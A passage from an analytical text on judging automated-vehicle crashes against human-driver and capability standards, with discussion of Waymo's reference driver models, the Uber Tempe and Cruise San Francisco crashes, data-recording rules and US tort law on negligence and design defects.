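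All of this assumes that the modelled driver fairly represents a careful one. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tests that assumption on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in abruptly and the driver had to brake. The cases come from a US project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their daily routes. The paper's counterfactual simulations remove the real driver's braking and keep the car at constant speed until the UN model being tested starts braking.

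The fixed-delay model reacted in 34 of the 38 events. It braked later than the real driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second across all 34, and it crashed three times. The real drivers avoided all three crashes. Three crashes in 34 events makes the model look better than it was, because in 14 of the 38 events the cars would have missed each other even if nobody had braked. The model failed in three of the 24 events that required a driver to act.

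An example with ordinary dimensions shows why. When a car 1.8 metres wide leaves the wandering zone in a lane 3.5 metres wide, its side is still about half a metre from the line. The model brakes 1.15 seconds later however fast the car is moving sideways, whereas people react sooner to a sharper movement. By the time the model brakes, a car drifting at 0.4 metres a second has just about reached the line, and one moving at 1.2 metres a second is already halfway across it. All three crashes involved cars moving sideways fast. In 63% of the events, the human driver had started braking while the other car was still wholly in its own lane, compared with 35% for the model.

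The annex's other driver model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the threat. It had no crashes, and it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events. Its median lead across all 38 was 0.7 seconds, and in five it braked more than 2 seconds earlier. Once it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues think it reacts to small movements that even a careful person would ignore. If so, a regulator using the model would call some crashes preventable that no human could have prevented, and would fail a machine that had driven as well as a human could.

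The three crashes should be interpreted with some caution, because the researchers used only emergencies that ended without a collision. Nearly all the recorded ones did, but this selection meant that no human driver in the comparison could have crashed. The researchers also excluded cases of distraction. The evidence on timing is harder to dismiss. Two thirds of these drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues suspect that as a group they were average or worse. A model of an especially careful driver should brake before such drivers do, but the fixed-delay model usually braked after them.

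The two official models of a careful human driver thus differ by more than a second in when they typically brake, or about 20 metres at 60 km/h. Neither can swerve. Although the Fuzzy Safety Model can ease off early, both models are meant for judging responses to a manoeuvre another vehicle has begun, so they help little in deciding how fast a careful person would have approached.

### Waymo's own human drivers

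Waymo's cars run in American cities, where Regulation 157 does not apply, and the company has built its own comparators. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo uses NIEON, the modelled driver from its Santa Monica comparison. Before Waymo releases software in a new area, it runs both the software and NIEON through a library of simulated emergencies, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. In each group of related scenarios, the software must have no more collisions than NIEON, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury.

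NIEON avoids the main fault of the fixed-delay model, because its reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent. Researchers looked at human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began, and measured the "ramp-up time" between the first sign of something surprising and the point where it was plain. Reaction time rises with ramp-up time in a straight line:

reaction time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

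The modeled driver reacts quickly to a car that swerves suddenly, because the ramp-up is short, and slowly to one that drifts over. The constant *a* sets how quick the driver is overall, and lowering it is roughly like picking a faster percentile of the population. Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, which makes the test stricter where people are most exposed.

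As validation, Kusano and colleagues cite NIEON's fit to human reaction times and its performance in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. When researchers put NIEON in the position of the driver responding to somebody else's mistake, it removed 84% of the risk of serious injury. This result shows that NIEON is a good driver, but not that it does what a careful human would do, as a comparator must. In one respect NIEON is clearly better than a human, because the simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right and then keeps whichever turned out best, while a person has to pick one without knowing the outcome.

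The test covers only emergencies that another road user starts. That restriction doesn't matter for a driver hit by someone running a red light, but it matters a great deal when the dispute is about the car's approach speed, as in Santa Monica. NIEON was also built to pass or fail software on groups of scenarios. Kusano and colleagues say it isn't feasible for the software to beat the model in every variation, so a car can do worse than NIEON in one emergency and still pass if it does well enough in the others. That is reasonable for deciding whether to release the software, but it means a pass can't be used to judge how the car handled a particular crash.

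In 2026 Waymo announced a successor called ReD, short for Reference Driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it, which Waymo did jointly with Delft University of Technology. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. The model represents a driver who expects to stay in lane, make progress and hit nothing. When another car threatens this, "surprise" builds up, and the driver makes a new plan once it passes a threshold.

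In one simulated emergency, the car ahead brakes hard. The modelled driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, because at a distance a slowing car grows only gradually in the driver's view. Surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes 0.2 seconds. The total of 1.4 seconds is close to the UN figure, but its parts change with the situation. If the first plan isn't working, the driver can switch to another, such as swerving.

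The validation was more demanding than any the UN models went through. The researchers adjusted the settings by hand until the model matched human behaviour in two situations: a car braking ahead, and an oncoming car swerving into the driver's lane. Then, without changing the settings, they tested the model on a third situation, in which a car turns right on a red light into the driver's path. They compared its responses with 26 people's first responses to each of two versions of this situation in a Canadian driving simulator. The model's median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the human medians, and it tended to crash in the version where people crashed.

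When a model is meant to imitate human drivers, a crash can count as a success. In the hardest version of the oncoming-car test, most of the human participants collided, and the model collided in 82% of runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate fell to 52%. When they removed the gradual build-up of surprise, so that it replanned at every moment, it avoided every collision in the harder junction test. Both changes made the model less like a human driver, but computers are good at replanning quickly and searching many options. A car that doesn't use these abilities can match ReD and still fall well short of the capability standard.

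Waymo presents ReD as a careful and competent driver, but the simulator participants were volunteers who had not been selected for care. If ReD reproduces their behaviour faithfully, including the collisions, it is a model of ordinary people who are paying attention. Matching their reaction times can't show whether such people are careful enough to serve as a legal standard.

Waymo also says ReD can anticipate risks and avoid getting into a conflict. Koopman thought NIEON lacked this ability, so it would be an improvement, but the published comparisons with human data don't yet test it. Each of the three situations involves one misbehaving vehicle. None includes a pedestrian or a queue of cars that might hide one, and the researchers supplied the driver's approach speed.

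### When the company builds the comparator

Waymo employees developed NIEON and helped to develop ReD, and the company uses both to assess its own cars. Waymo made NIEON stricter for pedestrians without any regulator insisting on it, so the company's involvement doesn't necessarily make the models lenient. But small changes in a model's settings can alter a verdict. With the 0.8 g braking assumed earlier, if the modeled human reacted a tenth of a second sooner or later, Waymo's 14 mph figure for Santa Monica would change to about 12 or 16 mph.

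Reaction times vary between people, and in the same person from day to day, so an estimate of how fast a human would have hit her should be a range of speeds with a percentile attached to each, not a single figure. Choosing which percentile counts as "careful" means deciding how much care people are owed, and there is no particular reason why the company under investigation should decide that.

Waymo has been fairly open about the difficulty. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) concedes in a footnote that experts can disagree about whether a given model is valid, and that a consensus model of human driving will take time. The company has since released the research code behind ReD under a licence that permits non-commercial research and benchmarking, so academics can look for weaknesses in it. It is less clear whether an expert paid by an injured person's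 lawyers could.

Outsiders can check crash rates more easily than they can rerun a single event. The crash reports are public, so Teoh and colleagues could start from them and apply their own definitions. Rerunning an event requires the car's sensor records, which Waymo holds. An investigator who gets those records should be able to vary both the approach speed and the reaction time, using settings that Waymo fixed before the crash. Otherwise the investigator can check Waymo's calculations but has to trust its assumptions.

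The UN's late-braking model came from Japan's association of car manufacturers, and its early-braking model came from researchers at the European Commission. Two models are too few to prove that manufacturers prefer later-braking comparators than public researchers do, but such a pattern would not be surprising.

### "Careful and competent" in British and UN law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles, which officials then use in deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

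The second aim is about totals, so fleet crash rates are the natural evidence for it. The first is ambiguous. "As safe as" a careful driver might mean having no more crashes per mile than careful drivers have, or doing what a careful driver would have done each time. A fleet that runs one red light in ten million miles could meet the crash-rate reading and fail the other. The Act leaves the choice between these readings to the principles.

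British courts have long applied nearly the same phrase. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, people commit careless driving when they fall below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The court must consider what the driver could be expected to notice and also anything the driver is shown to have known. If the part about actual knowledge applied to automated cars, then once a car's lidar had detected a man on a dark road, it would be hard to defend the car by arguing that a human would have missed him. The human baseline would then include some of what the car's own sensors had detected, but not what better sensors might have detected. The 2024 Act does not settle whether the rule applies to automated cars.

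Most of the Act has yet to be implemented. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus-style services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. That summer it collected evidence on what the safety principles should contain, including how to interpret "careful and competent".

The newest UN rules, a draft global regulation on automated driving systems, extend the same comparison well beyond motorway lane-keeping. A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It has to present its evidence in a safety case, let auditors examine how it manages safety, and keep reporting on how its vehicles perform in use. The UN working party agreed the text in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote scheduled for June.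 On that schedule, the regulation could take effect in early 2027 at the earliest, in the countries that apply it. The United States does not belong to the agreement under which countries recognise each other's UN approvals, so Waymo's American fleet would not need UN approval.

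## Working out what the system could have done

Anyone who knows where the road users were and how fast they were moving can run a reference driver model. Finding out what the machine could have done takes more evidence, because an investigator also has to know what its sensors picked up and how its software interpreted the signals. The work goes best in this order:

1. Recover the logs before anyone forms a view, including the logs from after the first impact.
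2. List what each sensor registered and when, with the software's classification of each object beside it.
3. Find the earliest moment at which the data supported the right action. Use only the data available at that moment, since hindsight makes any danger look obvious.
4. Simulate alternatives, changing one thing at a time.
5. Ask which of the alternatives were feasible before the event and what they would have cost, counting false alarms and delays as well as money.

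*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes something similar for courts. Courts would examine how an AI system operated, including what it predicted and what safeguards it had, and trace those features to the people who chose them. The public record is detailed enough to try the procedure on two crashes.

### The Uber death in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo carrying Uber's sensors and software, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

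By the next day, the local police chief, Sylvia Moir, had concluded from the car's video that the collision would have been difficult to avoid "in any kind of mode", human or automated, as Jenkins reported in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (2018). She soon called it "unavoidable", although her department's investigation had only just begun, as Phoenix New Times points out. When the police released the video, Fortune (2018) wrote that it raised new questions about her account.

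The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's logs to show what its radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detected before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | What the system registered |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her. Classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her. Classified as "other", not moving |
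| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane. The car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path. Emergency recognised, and a one-second pause begins |
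| 0.2 | Pause ends. An alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The software used an object's earlier positions only while its classification stayed the same. Every time the label changed, it discarded her track and started again, usually treating her as stationary. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. So although the sensors tracked her for more than five seconds, the software didn't predict that she would walk in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before it hit her.

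The installed sensors had collected enough information for the car to brake much earlier. Uber later reran the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's track when its label changed. The new software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, at about 290 feet, and began braking early enough to prevent the crash. Uber wrote the new software knowing what had gone wrong, so the result proves little about how well it would handle a different emergency.

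The one-second pause has received most of the blame. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over, but it didn't alert her. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

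Removing the pause alone would not have prevented the collision. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 73 feet away and doing 43 mph when the software recognised the emergency. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. At Uber's limit of 0.71 g, it needed about 87 feet. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with both limits in place the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, instead of 39. Uber later raised the limit on build-up to 20 m/s³. With that change and no pause, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. To avoid hitting her, it would have had to brake harder or start braking earlier.

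The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have supplied both. It could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with the factory system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the 20 simulations this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

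Volvo stood to benefit from that result, and its simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 44 mph, just above the 43 mph maximum for which the system's pedestrian function was designed. But Thatcham Research, a British testing body, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

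Before the crash, Uber and Volvo had regarded the two systems as incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system would take priority, which suggests that the fix was feasible earlier. Pedestrians in the road were also foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

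The worry about false alarms was more reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber, and needless hard braking would probably have caused more of these collisions. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so we don't know whether the change would have increased them at 45 mph.

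### What a human would have done in Tempe

The human operator in the car did no better than the software. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. People are poor at supervising automation that rarely fails, and a few months earlier Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

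An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet away and Herzberg was stepping into the next lane. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have taken up to 1.9 seconds from then to apply the brakes fully and still stopped in time. That figure seems too low, because it appears to assume that the car would keep its full speed during the 2.1 seconds it took to stop, when a braking car travels only half as far. Stopping took about 70 feet, which left 173 feet, or roughly 2.7 seconds, to react.

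The video had misled Moir, the police chief, about visibility. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much better lit than the recording suggests. In a police test, a driver could see an officer in dark clothing with a bicycle from 637 feet. That driver was going 5 mph and knew to look for someone, so the figure is too high for an ordinary driver. Moir's early statement was therefore probably wrong about a human driver and certainly wrong about a machine that had detected Herzberg from 350 feet.

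### The Cruise dragging in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped partway because of oncoming traffic. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by its lawyers, with a technical annex by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

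The first impact and the dragging need separate judgments. The Nissan struck the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, within view of the Cruise car's cameras. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and it sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. According to the annex, the car would have avoided contact if it had sent that command when she landed.

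That deadline fell at the moment she landed, so a car that waited for her to enter its lane would have had no time to react. A car that treated the Nissan's collision as a reason to brake would have had another 2.1 seconds. Yet according to the annex's summary, the Cruise car might still have hit her even if it had reacted to that collision. This is hard to reconcile with the annex's deadline, and any explanation must be in the blacked-out pages.

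The annex allows human drivers 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and concludes that a reasonable one would probably have hit her too. If the same 0.78-second deadline applies to a human, a driver who saw the Nissan hit her had about 2.1 seconds to reach the brake. Only the quickest would have managed it, so the conclusion is probably right for most people. (By the same range, most attentive drivers would have stopped in Tempe, and one who took the full 3 seconds would have hit Herzberg at about 24 mph.)

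These calculations begin when the Nissan hits the woman, but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) begins earlier. The Cruise car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law tells drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down. Then, 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths the software predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path. A careful driver who saw someone stranded in front of a moving car might have braked at that point, with about four seconds left. Much as in Santa Monica, the verdict depends on whether the comparison includes the approach.

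Koopman also objects that the annex keeps changing its standard of comparison. It treats the car as a highly capable robot when it accelerates towards a pedestrian, as an immature one when it loses track of her, and as a reasonable human when the question is how fast anybody could have braked. Each comparison might be defensible on its own, but an investigator who is free to switch between them can excuse almost anything.

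The dragging is much easier to judge. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again a twentieth of a second later. Its software had located the impact from the last available tracking data, but the woman was so close that the lidar sensors could detect only a raised leg. The software classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. A map error made matters worse, because the software did not accept the outermost lane, where the car already was, as a place to stop.

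The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a left-side camera from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because her body was obstructing a wheel and the resulting difference in wheel rotation triggered a fault response. According to the annex, an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

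If the car had stayed put, it would have blocked a lane for a few minutes. Cruise had reason to care about that, since the city had complained about its stalled cars, but a blocked lane is a minor harm compared with moving a car that may have a person underneath. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. A recall notice from NHTSA (2023), based on a report Cruise filed five weeks after the crash, covers 950 units and describes the remedy as a software update. Autonomous Vehicle International reports the company's explanation that its cars might try to pull over when they should have stayed where they were.

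### Three readings of "could have"

The verdicts on Tempe and the two parts of the Cruise crash vary with the reading.

| | Tempe | Cruise, first impact | Cruise, dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive human | Probably avoids it | Probably does not | Avoids it |
| Software as it ran | Could not avoid it | Could not avoid it | Could not avoid it |
| Same sensors, different software | Could avoid it | Could avoid it by braking when the Nissan hit her | Could avoid it |
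| Feasible different design | Could avoid it with the factory braking left on | Might avoid it with a safety driver aboard | Could avoid it with a safety driver aboard |

The narrowest reading excuses all three events and would excuse nearly anything else, because software almost always does what its code and inputs lead it to do. Engineers need that reading to find which part failed, but it is no use as a standard of conduct.

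Once different software is allowed, Tempe and the dragging become failures by both standards. The human baseline and the capability standard then give different results only for the first Cruise impact, where feasibility is also most open to argument. Crashes in the next lane are common enough, they often send people or wreckage sideways, and slowing down when one happens is a simple precaution. Engineers could have planned for that without foreseeing the exact sequence, which Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical" and for which nobody could be expected to write a rule. The precaution would also make the car slow down needlessly whenever the software detected a collision that had not happened, and Cruise has published nothing on how often that occurred.

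### When the maker leaves a sensor out

All of these judgments start from the sensors the maker chose to install. The main weakness of the capability standard is that it makes a car's duty depend on what it is equipped with, so a company can reduce that duty by installing less equipment.

The Tempe crash shows how large the reduction could be. Uber's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the recording from the system's forward camera shows her only from about two seconds before. At 44 mph, the car had to begin braking at full force about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. The software therefore had around 4.5 seconds to recognise the danger with radar, and would have had about 0.9 seconds with the camera alone. If a camera-only car had failed to recognise her in that time, its maker would have had a plausible excuse, and it would have gained that excuse by saving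 money on sensors.

Tesla and Waymo disagree about which sensors a self-driving car needs. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has long argued that a car can drive using cameras because people drive using their eyes, which applies the human baseline to hardware. Waymo also uses lidar and radar. Its sixth-generation system has fewer cameras and lidars than its fifth, however, so using fewer sensors does not always mean taking less care.

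Musk's argument would be stronger if cameras could do everything eyes can. In Tempe, the recording was much darker than the road looked to the investigators, though cameras have improved since 2018. In October 2024, the federal regulator opened an inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, where one would expect cameras to struggle. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. But four crashes in a fleet of more than two million cars are weak evidence of the crash rate, and these cars had human drivers who were supposed to be watching the road.

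Waymo's record over 271 million miles shows that a fleet with lidar can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not how much of the difference is due to lidar, because Waymo also has its own software, maps and choice of streets. Even if a company with a camera-only fleet published a comparable record, the two companies' crash rates would differ for many reasons besides sensors. The best test would be to run the same software with and without lidar on the same roads, but software trained to use lidar would be at a disadvantage without it.

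The cars in the Tempe and Cruise dragging cases both had lidar and had already collected the information they needed, so neither case supports the idea that more sensors are enough. Koopman says that good sensors and quick reactions only make safety possible, and that the software must still classify and track what the sensors detect. A missing sensor matters most when better software could not have made up for it, as with the delivery robot that had no microphone.

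The usual reply to the omitted-sensor problem is to read "could have done" as broadly as possible and compare the car with a feasible design, as some legal tests for design defects do. A company that leaves out lidar must then defend the omission, and it might succeed if lidar would have added a lot to the price and prevented few crashes.

The drawback of this reply is that experts must argue about cars that nobody has built. Suppose a camera-only car hits a pedestrian in fog. The pedestrian's expert says that lidar would have detected her at 80 metres. The maker's expert says that fog scatters laser light, that lidar would sometimes have contradicted the cameras, and that nobody knows how software written for both would have resolved the conflict. Both may be right, but to settle the matter they would have to design the other car, train its software and run it through the crash, and each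 side would make different choices in doing so.

The best evidence of what a system could have done is a design already in use, such as the Volvo's factory braking, which Thatcham could test on a track. A change the maker introduced soon after the failure is nearly as good, since it shows that the work was possible, though not that anyone should have thought of it sooner. Using improvements as evidence may discourage companies from making them, a problem known as the ratchet effect. A design that exists only in an expert's report deserves much less weight.

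Applying the rule for Holmes's blind man would also limit the problem, without the need to imagine another car. A car with a shorter detection range would have to drive more slowly. Testers can measure how far away the car reliably detects a person in dark clothing, at night or in fog, and calculate the highest speed from which it can stop within that distance. A maker that saves money by leaving out a sensor would then have to accept slower journeys. The rule works well for people already in the road, but less well for a child hidden behind a parked car, whom lidar may not detect either.

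### Who holds the logs

Almost every step of the procedure depends on records that the company controls. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive dataset and replayed the sensor data at the agency's request. Investigators could check part of Uber's data against the Volvo's control modules, which had recorded 8 to 15 seconds of data. The two records matched on how the car had moved, but investigators could not use the modules to confirm what Uber's lidar had detected.

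A bereaved family is in a weaker position than a federal agency to show what the system could have done. US law bars people suing for damages from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence, although the agency's rules allow them to use the factual reports its investigators file separately. The jury may therefore never see the most careful public reconstruction of the crash.

In the Cruise case, the company paid for the technical analysis. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and engineers, and states in its annex that it cannot guarantee the material was accurate or complete. Stanford CIS (2024) describes the firm as known for working with defendants and notes that the annex is heavily redacted. Outsiders cannot repeat the work. These limits don't make the analysis wrong, and some of its findings hurt Cruise.

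What regulators knew in the first days was also disputed. Cruise said in a statement that California suspended its driverless permits partly because, according to the state's motor vehicle department, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Employees told the company's lawyers that they had played the full video, or tried to, and the lawyers found that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. Journalists saw only a version that ended around the moment of impact. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Anyone relying on the shorter video would have judged only the first impact, which is much easier to excuse than the dragging.

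Recording rules in 2026 vary a good deal, and many cover what the system did better than what its sensors detected. UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs when an automated lane-keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) describes a German requirement to log malfunctions and accidents as well as when the system switches on or off, and Chinese rules that require a data recorder and remote monitoring during road tests. Records like these can show who was driving, but they could not have shown that Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg.

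California's vehicle code requires more: automated cars must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. That would cover everything that mattered in the Tempe crash. In the Cruise crash, it would cover the approach but might not cover the dragging, which began after the collision. A better rule would require recording until the car had come to rest and somebody had checked around it.

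A company that is required to keep data may not have to share it. Under a 2015 federal law, the data in a car's event recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. This protects the privacy of ordinary motorists, but the owner of a robotaxi is usually the company under investigation. Regulators can demand the records, while an injured person normally has to sue and then ask the court to order their release.

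European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring a new Product Liability Directive into national law, and it will apply to products that go on the market after that date. Under the directive, once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker can prove otherwise.

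## Applying tort law

Records of what a system detected help an injured person only if they are relevant to something that person has to prove. In a claim for damages, what the person has to prove depends on tort law, the law on compensating people for wrongful harm outside any contract. Tort law already includes both standards. Courts developed the human baseline in a case about a man who stacked his hay badly, and they applied something close to the capability standard in a case about tugboats without radios.

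### From the hayrick to the tugboat

An English landowner called Menlove built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him over several weeks that the hay was likely to catch fire by itself, but he said he would chance it. He cut a chimney through the rick, but it caught fire anyway and destroyed the cottages. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), his lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement and should not be liable for not being more intelligent. Chief Justice Tindal said that a standard based on each man's own judgement would vary as much as the length of each man's foot. The judges instead held Menlove to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

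The reasonable person is careful, not average, so Menlove could not have escaped liability by showing that half the farmers in the county stacked hay as he did. An AI company also could not escape liability by showing that its software performed as well as it could.

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law written by the judges, lawyers and academics of the American Law Institute. Section 11 makes an allowance for physical disability, as Holmes did for the blind man, but none for an adult's poor judgement. Applied loosely to machines, this would mean making an allowance for what a car's sensors can't detect, but not for its software's failure to interpret the signals. In Tempe the sensors worked and the software failed, so on this analogy Uber, like Menlove, would get no allowance.

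Under Section 12, if someone has more skill or knowledge than most people, a jury takes it into account in deciding whether they were careful. A driver who found ice on a bridge an hour ago must use that knowledge when she comes back, although a driver who didn't know about the ice would have no reason to slow down. Negligence law therefore counts a person's advantages, even though it mostly ignores their shortcomings.

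If courts treated an automated car as the driver, its fast braking would count as skill and its lidar detections as knowledge, much as they might under Britain's careless-driving rule. The human baseline would then rise most of the way to the capability standard. This higher baseline would not always require more caution, because a careful person with the car's reactions could safely have driven past the Santa Monica queue faster than one with ordinary reactions.

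Section 12 covers only abilities the actor already has. A company wouldn't be at fault under it for leaving out a sensor, but it might be under another line of cases. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs that received them had taken shelter. Neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug owners didn't supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the appeals judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. Some owners did supply radios, and Hand wrote that "they were right, and the others too slack". He also wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new and available device, and that the courts decide in the end what care requires.

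A radio was cheap and a barge was not. Hand later put this kind of comparison into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. A party fails to take care if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss.

Suppose that each time a car passes a school queue, it has a one in ten million chance of hitting a child when slowing down would have prevented it, and that the harm would amount to $100,000. The expected harm, P × L, is then one cent. Slowing from 17 to 15 mph takes the Waymo about a second. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the burden of slowing, B, is a little over half a cent, so it is careless not to slow. A human driver would have to slow to about 12 mph to get the same protection, which takes more than three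 seconds and costs nearly two cents, so under the formula it is not careless for the human to keep going at 17 mph.

Those figures are invented, apart from the speeds and times, and P is very hard to estimate for rare events. Juries seldom hear the formula, since judges usually just ask them about reasonable care. But the example shows that a court can weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk without using a human as the standard. It can require a precaution of a machine but not of a person because the precaution is easier for the machine.

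### Judging the product

An injured person can also sue over a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, describes three kinds of defect that courts recognise. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own blueprint, as an exploding soda bottle does. It can also lack an adequate warning, or have a defective design even if the factory built it as planned. Most disputes about AI concern design, and American courts have two tests for design defects.

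Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Consumers may expect more or less safety than a human driver provides or than engineers could have achieved.

The consumer expectations test is hard to apply to AI because people have no settled expectations about much of what it does. Most would expect a self-driving car not to hit a stationary lorry, but few have any idea how often it should brake for a shadow. According to the notes in *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, jurors in some cases must first decide whether ordinary consumers can form reasonable minimum safety expectations about the product.

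The risk-utility test is closer to Hand's formula. The injured person has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This is the capability standard with a limit on cost, so the maker need not have chosen the safest possible design. In Florida an injured person can win on this test alone. In revising the state's standard jury instructions, the Florida Supreme Court (2020) deleted an "and" that had joined the two tests.

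The same revision brought in wording from Florida's state-of-the-art defence, a statute under which jurors judge a design by the scientific and technical knowledge available when the maker built the product, not when the injury happened. This standard differs from industry custom, although manufacturers sometimes argue as if the two were the same. Engineers may know how to do something years before most companies do it, and most tug owners were similarly slow to install radios.

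| Legal test | Comparator | Nearest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A reasonably careful person | Human baseline |
| Negligence, with superior skill or knowledge | A careful person with that skill or knowledge | Between the two |
| Manufacturing defect | The maker's own blueprint | Neither |
| Design defect, consumer expectations | The product an ordinary consumer expects | Neither |
| Design defect, risk-utility | A feasible alternative design | Capability |

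### Machine, maker or user

Before choosing a row of that table, a court has to know whether it is judging the machine's act, the developer's choices or the decision of whoever relied on the system. Widen and Koopman, Abbott, and Diamantis have all proposed ways to judge the machine's act. But nobody can currently sue a piece of software, so a claim has to be against a person or a company.

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, thinks this is right. She argues that AI systems pass on harm that begins with human conduct, and that the real difficulty is that this conduct is spread over many people. If judges accept that a system is "autonomous" and "unpredictable", they may overlook what people could have done to prevent the harm.

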